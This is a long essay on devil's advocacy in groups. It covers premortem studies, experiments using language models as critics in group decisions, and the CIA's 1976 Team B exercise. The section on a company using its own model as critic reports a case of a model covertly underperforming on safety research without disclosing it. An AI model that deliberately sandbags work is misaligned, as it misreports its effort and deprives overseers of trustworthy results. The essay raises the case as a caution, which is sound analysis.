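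One of Klein's examples comes from a project to give military planners better software for air campaigns. In the premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on some laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run when people needed quick results. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. This is a small hidden profile, since one person knew about the problem and others knew the solution, but neither had come up in the ordinary meeting.

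### Why assuming failure might help

People often hold back at the start of a project, when, according to McKinsey Quarterly, harmony in a team is greatest and raising problems can seem obstructive or disloyal. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed, so finding a good reason for the failure becomes a way to impress colleagues. McDermott (2023) recalls that in a premortem Klein ran some two decades earlier, she felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room.

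McDermott also took a class that Klein taught at a 2022 conference. Klein let people read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away. Commenting on a workshop agenda carries little risk, so the silence looks more like deference than fear. A leader who asks for criticism and hears none shouldn't conclude that nobody has noticed a problem.

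Klein also thinks that assuming failure changes how people think, as well as what they are willing to say. People who ask what might go wrong usually still assume the plan will work, which limits what they consider. If they treat the failure as certain, they can explain it instead of arguing about whether it will happen. Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for imagining that a future event has already happened and looking back at its causes.

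In a premortem everybody has the same assignment, so the group can't dismiss one member as the person playing the critic, as it can with an assigned devil's advocate. People also write before they hear anyone else, which protects them from the pressure to conform that Asch's students felt. But the failure is still imagined, and the objections are still made at the leader's request. If Nemeth is right that people discount criticism made on request, they may discount the items on a premortem list too. The premortem experiments don't settle this, because they compared the method with other exercises and not with a colleague who sincerely opposed the plan.

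### The 30% claim

Articles about premortems often cite a figure of 30% from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the study does not support the claim in Klein's article that prospective hindsight improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

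The claim has become stronger as people have repeated it. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of firms that work at US Department of Energy sites, wrote in its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) that the method had increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics can help patients stop smoking, describes the 1989 finding as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which would be a very impressive improvement in forecasting if it were true.

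Premortems may still work, but the 1989 study, the only research that Klein's article cited, did not test them. The evidence for them therefore has to come from later experiments.

### Longer lists and better ones

The best test of whether premortems uncover real problems is an experiment that Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016. As Collins describes it, they recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. They trained each team in either premortems or traditional brainstorming, then gave all the teams 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

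A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method a team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both. Requiring both was sensible because an absurd risk can score high on creativity, and an obvious one, such as the project running late, can score high on plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and recommended more effective changes to the plan.

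The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The people who ran the historical project had missed some "black swans" (risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic). The premortem teams were better at identifying these. This is good evidence that a premortem can produce sound objections, and much stronger evidence than a count of reasons.

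The experiment was small, though. Each team had four to six people, so there were between 17 and 25 teams, or around ten for each method. Gallop's dissertation on the same research, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests, a more modest claim than "premortems work". It is also hard to tell which part of the method helped. If the brainstorming teams talked from the start, as people usually do, the premortem teams differed from them both in assuming failure and in having time to write alone. Silent writing might explain some of the advantage, and a team could add it to any meeting without assuming failure.

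Other exercises that make people think about failure may do nearly as well. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or an exercise in which they imagined the worst case. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or solutions people produced. In a later experiment there, with 82 people and a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The methods led people to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so using more than one may be worthwhile for an important plan. The premortem may be most useful when the plan is new to the people examining it.

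### The Savannah River records

The largest field record comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. Contractors there tried a premortem soon after Klein's article appeared and listed 46 risks in about two hours. They adopted the method, and EFCOG later reviewed 39 of their premortems, in which they had identified 1,232 risks. The lists ranged from 11 to 60 risks and averaged 32. A typical session took about three hours, including time to work out how to handle each risk.

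The contractors had adapted the procedure for large engineering projects. The silent writing could last up to 20 minutes. They recommended inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who was likely to challenge its assumptions. Such a person is useful to an insular group because a premortem can only bring out what the people in the room know or can imagine.

After the premortem, the projects went through a more conventional review, in which people examined each activity, such as design or testing, for further risks. Premortems produced 313 (74%) of the 425 risks that ended up in project risk registers. EFCOG concluded that premortems were far more efficient than the alternatives and should be standard good practice.

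Going first gave the premortem an advantage in reaching 74%, because any risk that both methods would have found counted towards it. If the contractors had reversed the order, the conventional review might well have had the larger share. The later reviews also found about the same mix of serious and minor risks as the premortems. Of the premortem risks, 19% were in the two most serious categories. If the same proportion holds for the 112 risks that the premortems missed, around 20 of them were serious.

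The records also show why the number of risks listed is a poor measure of a premortem's value. EFCOG graded the risks from 19 projects, and project premortems produced 34 risks on average, so these 19 probably listed about 650 in total. If the register figures cover the same projects, fewer than half of those risks were entered in a register. Some of the rest were no doubt duplicates that the project team merged, but others may not have been worth keeping.

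The reviewers were practitioners judging their own method without a control group, and the report's point of contact was the risk manager of the Savannah River contractor. EFCOG says that other methods produce only a fraction as many risks in the same time, but gives no figures for those methods. The review is good evidence that busy engineers can run premortems for years and get long, usable lists from them. It doesn't show that they found more risks than they would have with another half-day exercise.

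### Lower confidence

Researchers have most often tested how premortems affect confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had already failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Since people who list cons also think about what is wrong with a plan, the difference suggests that treating the failure as certain has its own effect.

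The students then came up with solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem, because they had the most confidence to regain. The rise may have been reasonable if their solutions were good. But it means a team can be briefly alarmed by a premortem, write down some remedies and feel reassured. Whether it should feel reassured depends on whether anyone carries out the remedies.

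*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, compared imagined failure with imagined success. Fifty-three students evaluated a university's plan to deal with a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, others that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the others, a large difference that the researchers put at 0.81 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no detectable difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in a group, but with so few students it could easily have missed a real one.

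Neither experiment in the poster had an ordinary brainstorming group, though readers sometimes take the poster for a test of premortems against brainstorming, perhaps because its subtitle mentions brainstorming. Keysor and colleagues report ratings of confidence and understanding, but they conclude that a small change in procedure led to better ideas.

Losing confidence is an improvement only if the team had too much of it. These experiments did not test which plans deserved confidence, so a premortem might discourage a team with a good plan as much as a team with a bad one. Explaining how something could happen can also make it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the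 event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. Later experiments found the same bias with elections and sporting events. So a team could lose confidence in its plan because it had spent an hour explaining a failure, even if every explanation was poor.

Quicker methods may also reduce overconfidence. *The world is more uncertain than you think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced theirs. The experiment did not involve premortems, and the officials were not evaluating their own plans. But if a leader only wants people to be less sure of themselves, a brief lesson in judging uncertainty might be enough, so the better reason to hold a premortem is to find specific problems.

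### A side effect on blame

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) is the research most critical of premortems. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. They predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or were given no imagining exercise.

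| Task | Participants | Paid according to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football | 708 | Yes |
| Reaching a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people who imagined failing were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results, such as doing more research or revising a prediction. Gandhi and colleagues recommend caution in adopting the method until researchers have studied its side effects.

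This warning is reasonable, but it may not apply fully to teams. People predicting basketball games are often right to blame injuries and luck. The result for health goals is more worrying, because people have more control over those. These participants also worked alone, and a person who would never blame their own laziness may be willing to point out a colleague's unrealistic schedule. Still, a whole team could also blame outside causes. At a very large company that Klein describes, one executive suggested that an environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency for revising its policies. Both are worth planning for, but neither is a criticism of anyone in the room. A facilitator could correct for this by asking everyone to include at least one mistake the team itself had made.

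### Who gets to see the list

In Klein's procedure, the project manager hears every objection as people read them out, so the objections reach the person who decides if that person is the project manager. If someone more senior decides, somebody has to pass the list on, and then people have reasons to keep it short or not to write it down.

In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) draw on the work of an external red team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007, which reviewed strategies and military concepts for the Pentagon. The team carried out a couple of dozen concept reviews, and Miller and Rosenblum say that both the team and the concepts' sponsors learned something new from a premortem every time. They also recommend the method for broader defence strategies. As with Klein's examples, the people who ran the premortems were also the ones who judged them useful.

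Miller and Rosenblum then use the method to ask how a premortem itself could go wrong. Opponents inside the government could tell the secretary of defence that a strategy must be bad, since its own supporters had found a dozen major problems in an hour. Someone could leak the results, or just the fact that a premortem had taken place, to Congress or the press. Participants could also use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan in a hopeless effort to remove all risk. For these reasons, Miller and Rosenblum held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

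This secrecy is understandable, but it has drawbacks. If nobody writes down the list of risks, the team can't review it every few months, as Klein advises, a senior official who wasn't in the room can't see it, and nobody can later ask why the group ignored a warning. A trusted group is also likely to be insular. Secrecy may well make people more candid, so the best compromise might be to record the risks and the planned responses without recording who said what, though the list itself could still leak.

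### Changed plans

Teams that identify a risk in a premortem do not always act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year making computer games. Each team held a premortem early in the project, listing on average 17.8 different reasons why the game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler.

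Perhaps this was because simplifying a game means giving up things its designers want to make, whereas promising to communicate better doesn't require giving anything up. There was no comparison group, so even fewer teams might have simplified their games without a premortem. But these were real teams with a year of work ahead of them, and they had identified the problem themselves. More objections would not have helped these teams much, because they had trouble acting on the ones they already had.

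Some advisers do not expect a premortem to stop a project. Koller and Lovallo say that it should take place after the decision to go ahead, to reduce risks rather than reopen the decision, and that the chief executive should not run it. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes a similar guess from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate who did much to popularise the method. He thought that a premortem would generally not make people abandon a plan they were about to adopt, but that they would probably adjust it in ways everyone would recognise as beneficial.

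This limit lets people speak more freely about a project's weaknesses, because they know they are not putting it at risk, and it gives the project's champion less reason to defend it. But it also makes the premortem a poor safeguard against a plan that should not go ahead. A group that wants to know whether to proceed would have to hold the exercise before committing, and would probably need to agree in advance which findings would make it stop.

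Premortems do lead to smaller changes. Klein describes a research project in which a senior executive suggested during a premortem that the team had run out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the schedule. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, report that their own premortem revealed risks they had not anticipated and helped them deal with those risks. But people whose premortems achieved nothing are less likely to write about them.

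### Better results

The best evidence that premortems improve team performance comes from a field experiment with army cadets. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an early report on 48 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the US programme that trains officers at universities. A fuller account later gave the number as 52. Small teams completed six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. They used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and evaluated their plans in their usual way for the other half.

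When the teams used the premortem, they made better plans and significantly fewer errors. They also fixated less on approaches that were not working. The exercise did not add to the total time on the course. These results are encouraging because they include actual errors on an obstacle course, not just opinions about a plan, and because each team served as its own comparison. But there can't have been many teams, and the cadets knew which method they were using. They also carried out their plans within minutes, so the results don't show whether the shortened premortem would work over months of deadlines, or under a manager who had already promised the project to somebody else.

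There is very little evidence on how well premortems work in long projects. Klein says that the air-campaign software was highly successful, but nobody knows how it would have done if the silent team member had not spoken up. Recent work, such as the tobacco study, tends to use premortems as a planning tool without testing them. The Savannah River contractors are probably in the best position to learn more, because they have years of lists from real projects. They could check which of the listed risks later occurred, which costly problems were missing from the lists, and whether projects went over budget less often when the team had acted on what it found. To learn whether the premortem itself made the difference, they would also have to randomly assign some new projects to another method.

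## Experiments with AI models as devil's advocates

Researchers have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as devil's advocates. In experiments, these models have led groups to share more facts and made junior members more satisfied with the discussion. In one experiment from November 2026, groups also made many more correct decisions, but the AI did several things besides object, so it is unclear how much the objections contributed.

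### Why give the job to a machine

The main reason for using an AI model as a devil's advocate is social. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) points out that a person who keeps playing the critic may end up disliked or isolated, and may argue badly for a position they don't believe in. A model can keep objecting without tiring or facing social or career consequences, and it can follow a fast conversation while tracking who hasn't spoken. It is also cheap. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional meeting facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

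A model could also speak for someone else, such as a junior employee who is afraid to contradict the boss. The employee would send an objection privately to the AI, which would post it in its own words. In principle this solves the problem of members staying silent, but it went badly in the experiment that tried it.

An early test gave only modest support for using AI as a devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from a separate AI system, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The devil's advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, argued against either that prediction or the group's majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or kept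 replying throughout.

Only the advocate that kept arguing against the prediction made groups significantly more accurate than a control group, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.047, with four versions tested). The versions that attacked the majority, which is the traditional job of a devil's advocate, had no clear effect. Members of the most accurate groups also gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so a leader who judged the advocate by how people felt afterwards would have dropped the version that worked.

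### Comfort and participation

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI critic could protect a junior member from pressure to conform. They formed 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", who chatted online about whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The juniors believed that a quarter of their pay depended on the seniors' assessment of them. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. For one of the two decisions, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

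With the AI present, the juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and with the outcome from 4.1 to 5.0. Their psychological safety, the feeling that they could speak up without suffering for it, rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, an increase that could easily be chance with 12 juniors.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 groups. Half received counterarguments as before. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI paraphrased and posted as its own. The juniors' safety scores with counterarguments match the 2025 figures exactly, so 12 of the groups are probably the same, and the two papers should not count as independent successes.

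The private messages backfired. Juniors who could use them scored 3.17 for psychological safety, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without an AI, and they felt more marginalised and less influential. They did not send more messages, and although they typed somewhat more text, the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Several juniors described watching the group overlook their objections when the AI raised them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn before their point appeared, and by then the conversation might have moved on.

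Presenting the junior's objection as the AI's protected the junior, but it also took away a good reason for the seniors to take the objection seriously, because they did not know that a colleague might be behind the AI's messages. Overall, the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither decision had a correct answer, so this result shows that the seniors had the power but not whether the groups chose badly.

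Comfort may also depend on whether people know the critic is an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three without telling them that some teammates were AI models. People identified only 31% of the AI teammates. Those with one contrarian AI teammate scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety than people in all-human groups, and those with two scored 0.88 lower. Human raters also judged the discussions with contrarians to be worse.

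In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, everyone knew the counterarguments came from an AI, and comfort did not fall. People may find criticism easier to take from a machine than from someone they believe to be a colleague. But Lee's AI was also instructed to be empathetic and ask questions, so its tone might explain the difference just as well.

A more neutral bot can widen a discussion without arguing for a side. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two experiments with almost 4,400 people, who discussed in groups of four or five whether health care should use AI. The bot posted three times in ten minutes, each time with an argument that nobody had mentioned. Groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 distinct arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, while groups with it raised between 16.2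 and 17.4.

The researchers had hoped the bot would also encourage quieter people, much as a single dissenter freed Asch's students to disagree. But the bot made no difference to how evenly people took part, and in the second experiment people who had the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute.

### Correct decisions

Two larger experiments used hidden profiles, so they can show whether AI help makes groups more accurate. Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city had 6 points and its closest rival had 2, using the same scoring as for the job candidates in the three judges example, but each member received a selection of facts that favoured the rival. Some groups had no help, some saw one message urging them to share what they knew, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator.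 The AI asked quiet members to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons, but it never argued against a choice, so it was not a devil's advocate.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among three candidates for a university post. Their GPT-5-based AI summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members. When a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, it also played devil's advocate by putting forward another candidate. It messaged either the whole group or each member privately. In both experiments the AI had no information about which option was best.

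| Task | Help the groups received | Number of groups | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a city | None | 70 | 31% |
| Choosing a city | One message about sharing facts | 71 | 21% |
| Choosing a city | Human facilitator | 70 | 30% |
| Choosing a city | AI facilitator that did not argue | 70 | 23% |
| Choosing a candidate | None | 46 | 33% |
| Choosing a candidate | AI that messaged members privately | 46 | 57% |
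| Choosing a candidate | AI that messaged the whole group | 46 | 57% |

In the city experiment, the AI improved participation but not the groups' choices. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups without help. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect on choices, compared with no help, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Members rated the task and their group about the same in all four conditions.

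The groups also made poor use of the facts they did mention. If they had added up the points raised for and against each city, 63% of the groups with the AI would have chosen the best one, but only 23% did. Among groups without help, the figures were 60% and 31%. This agrees with Klocke's finding that getting facts mentioned is not enough, and it is a reason to want a critic who argues from the facts as well as collecting them.

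In the more successful experiment, the AI played devil's advocate, among other things. Its advantage of 24 percentage points was statistically significant, but with 46 groups in each condition, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Nearly all participants saw a summary and most saw a devil's-advocate message, but no group received the objections alone, so the summaries might have accounted for most of this advantage. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a separate condition for each kind of message.

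The candidate task was also easier because each member's information favoured a different candidate, so somebody in every group had reason to prefer the right one from the start. Having such a member had greatly helped groups in the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. An insular board whose members share one mistaken view looks more like the groups in the city experiment, where the AI did not help.

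The scoring is also a reason for caution. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous, whether or not they were right. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from lone holdouts joining a correct majority rather than from more groups working out the answer. Groups with the AI also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, which is odd for a tool partly meant to prevent premature agreement, although they often agreed on the right one.

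### Do people discount an AI's objections?

People do not seem to dismiss an argument merely because an AI wrote it, although Nemeth's work suggests that they respond less to a critic who was asked to object. That would make an AI the least persuasive critic of all, since it raises every objection on assignment and shows no courage in doing so. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), however, describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and it made no significant difference whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. Vuk and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between bots they labelled as AI and bots they did not.

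But these people were reading about college athletes' pay or chatting with strangers about health care, and they didn't have to give up a plan of their own. The seniors who ignored the AI had a preference to defend and authority over the person who disagreed. Perhaps people judge an AI's argument on its merits when they have no stake in the answer, and use its source as an excuse to dismiss it when they do. An AI is also easier to ignore than a colleague because ignoring it isn't rude. Lee and colleagues suggest that groups could require every member to reply briefly to the AI's objection before closing the decision, which would make the objection harder to ignore.

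People may also treat an AI as an outsider. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts a 1990 variation on Asch's experiment in which people publicly conformed 58% of the time under pressure from their own group, but only 8% when the majority were outsiders. If people do see an AI as an outsider, its agreement might do little to embolden a lone human dissenter. None of these experiments tested that directly.

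People are also probably more likely to trust an AI's objection if they can check it. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* describes an experiment in which people trusted information from an AI only if they could verify it against what they already knew. This is a problem for an insular group, because the most valuable objections often rely on facts that none of its members know. An AI critic should therefore cite a document or test result that people can look up.

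It is also possible that most of the benefit comes from good questions, whoever asks them. Han and Martelaro had 45 design students, each working alone, plan a new version of a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Students who faced an AI critic reconsidered their plans more than students who simply reflected, but so did students who followed written instructions based on the same method. The students who faced the AI critic did generate and discard more ideas. Still, a company could try handing out a page of good questions before building an AI critic.

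None of these experiments tested whether groups solving a problem with a correct answer respond differently to the same objection when it comes from an AI, a person assigned to dissent or a sincere dissenter. Any estimate of how persuasive an AI critic is compared with a human one is therefore mostly guesswork.

### Groups of models agree too easily

A company might also have several models debate a plan, or simulate its own committee to see what objections come up. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a good reason to be wary of this. Shao replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, with an AI agent standing in for each person and starting from that person's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans ended in full agreement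 51% of the time. Agents running on a DeepSeek model did so 85% of the time in its ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Agents running on Qwen3-14B also agreed more often than people.

The agents' agreement did not show that their answer was correct. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 74% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. In the original puzzle, hiding the agents' messages from one another cut full agreement from 87% to 31% in ordinary mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The agents in reasoning mode therefore agreed mostly because they reasoned alike, not because they gave in to each other, so ten copies of one model should not count as ten independent critics.

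The agents also often abandoned their initial answers, keeping them in 35% of cases in ordinary mode and 17% in reasoning mode. Many of these changes were corrections, which help in solving a puzzle, but a devil's advocate has to keep arguing when the group pushes back. Seniors in the study by Lee and colleagues similarly noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's. The percentages come from one logic puzzle, though, and agents explicitly told to disagree might hold out longer.

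### An AI company's own model as critic

For a company that builds advanced AI, the obvious choice of devil's advocate is its own model, which is already available and can read confidential plans without anyone sending them outside. But the people whose plan it would criticise also train it, write its instructions, choose what it sees and can switch it off. If they are wrong about what makes a system safe, they may have trained the same mistake into the model. These concerns are inferences from who controls the model, since none of these experiments tested whether models criticise their own developers' plans more leniently.

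OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The report did not concern criticism of company plans, but it seems reasonable to infer that an AI critic could also do a poor job without its users noticing.

A rival company's model would at least come from different trainers. However, even the AI in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, which knew nothing about the candidates, had to read the whole discussion. Few companies would let a competitor's system do that. Running a model with downloadable weights on the company's own computers would keep the discussion private, but the company would still write the model's instructions. The company could also have someone outside the deciding group insert serious flaws into plans, then test any AI critic on them. This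 would show whether the critic can find the kinds of mistake the tester thought of, but not whether it can find those that everyone at the company has missed.

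## The 1976 Team B exercise

In 1976 the CIA gave outside critics access to its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and let them argue against its conclusions. The critics sincerely disagreed with the agency, and Nemeth's experiments suggest this should have made them more useful than people assigned to argue a view they don't hold. Their objections reached senior officials and soon the newspapers. But most of their specific claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be wrong, and they consistently exaggerated the danger.

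The exercise had three outside panels. Two studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, asked what Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. "Team B" usually means Pipes's panel, which caused nearly all the controversy.

### The complaint about the estimates

Every year the American intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces, mainly the missiles, submarines and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to the United States. By the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, were complaining that these estimates understated Soviet strength.

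They had a good case about the 1960s. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. It had 1,371. But he also describes an earlier overestimate. In December 1957 the agencies predicted up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four. This record gave people good reason to distrust the estimates, but not to assume that the next error would be an underestimate.

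The CIA also raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The revision meant that the same weapons had cost more. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, says the higher estimate made the Soviet threat seem greater. But Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defence, told President Ford in May 1976 that the agency had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that "it makes no difference in their force strength", according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

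The proposal for outside critics came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and other prominent people who reviewed the agencies' work. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, handed Ford a letter proposing a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the agencies' evidence and see whether they reached the same conclusions.

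William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted and, with the unanimous support of the other agencies' chiefs, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in progress, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recounts in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). He also had current and recently retired CIA staff review the agency's record. Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, later said that their 75-page study was so damning that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, had no option but to accept the experiment. Olmer worked for the board that wanted the experiment and may have exaggerated, but if he is right, some of the most persuasive criticism of the CIA came from its own current and former staff.

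The board repeated its proposal in April 1976, and Bush agreed. A CIA official drafted the letter setting out the ground rules for the exercise, which the board would send to Bush, and asked Bush's permission to pass the draft to the board. Bush wrote on the request, "let her fly!! OK".

### Choosing the critics

The technical panels examined Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Pipes says the CIA had little trouble finding members for them because the questions were narrow. The panel on Soviet objectives also needed political judgment, and two people the agency approached to lead it did not take the job. Bush then picked Pipes on his staff's recommendation.

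Pipes asked CIA officials whether his panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. They told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) described the panel's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the agencies believed, and no one asked the panel to look for a case that they were less so.

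The agency gave Pipes a list of candidates, and he chose two. He proposed nine others, and the agency rejected two of them. The resulting group of ten included Daniel Graham, a recently retired head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence. That summer Nitze was also helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which would campaign for higher defence spending and against a new arms treaty. Team B stated that its members had been "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat.

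Accounts differ on who chose the panels. The Senate committee says members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing all three. Pipes says he chose his own colleagues and had never met anyone on the board before he joined Team B. Either way, Bush's CIA approved the names.

Team B shows how a sponsor can steer a review without telling anyone what to conclude, by choosing people who already hold the desired view, giving them a question that points towards it and asking them to argue. Ten people who already agree can produce a predictable report without any dishonesty. This answers Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B and asked whether the committee was accusing the team's members of academic dishonesty when it called the outcome predetermined. Although Team B disagreed with the CIA, its members resembled an insular group because they agreed with one another on the main question.

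Pipes recalls heated exchanges among the panel's members over the final part of the report, and for a while they seemed likely to need separate majority and minority statements. But all of them took the sombre view.

### The confrontation

Team B had at most twelve weeks to absorb a vast amount of secret material, and admitted that its report suffered from the haste. Early on, the CIA asked the panel not to engage in "recriminations" about past estimates, but the panel refused. Pipes argued that a corrected estimate would be of little use if the agency went back to the methods that had produced the faulty ones. He compared examining those methods to the Challenger inquiry, which looked at NASA's management as well as the booster that failed.

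The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, who led the official estimate, let his junior staff speak first. In Pipes's account, one of them began criticising Team B in a condescending tone, but when a panel member asked him a question, he sat with his mouth open, unable to answer. Pipes thought the analysts, some barely out of graduate school, were bound to be intimidated by generals, senior officials and professors. The Senate committee also faulted the agencies for this mismatch. Team B's success in the debate was weak evidence about Soviet missiles, because a senior person can silence a junior one whether right or wrong.

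On 2 December both sides presented their findings to the advisory board. Pipes says he listened "with mounting disbelief" as the CIA's team put forward an estimate that agreed with his panel on all essential points. Stoertz disputed this in a published reply. He wrote that the agencies' concern had grown over several years as evidence of the Soviet build-up accumulated, and that they had accepted some valid points from all three panels without adopting their views. The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

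Garthoff, writing after the government had declassified most of the records, found that Team B had little direct effect. It made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged the military intelligence services, which already took a darker view. Where later estimates of particular weapons moved towards Team B's position, he attributed the change to new evidence. In the final 1976 estimate, the military services added a more alarming dissent to the main text, and the State Department added a milder one.

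### The leaks

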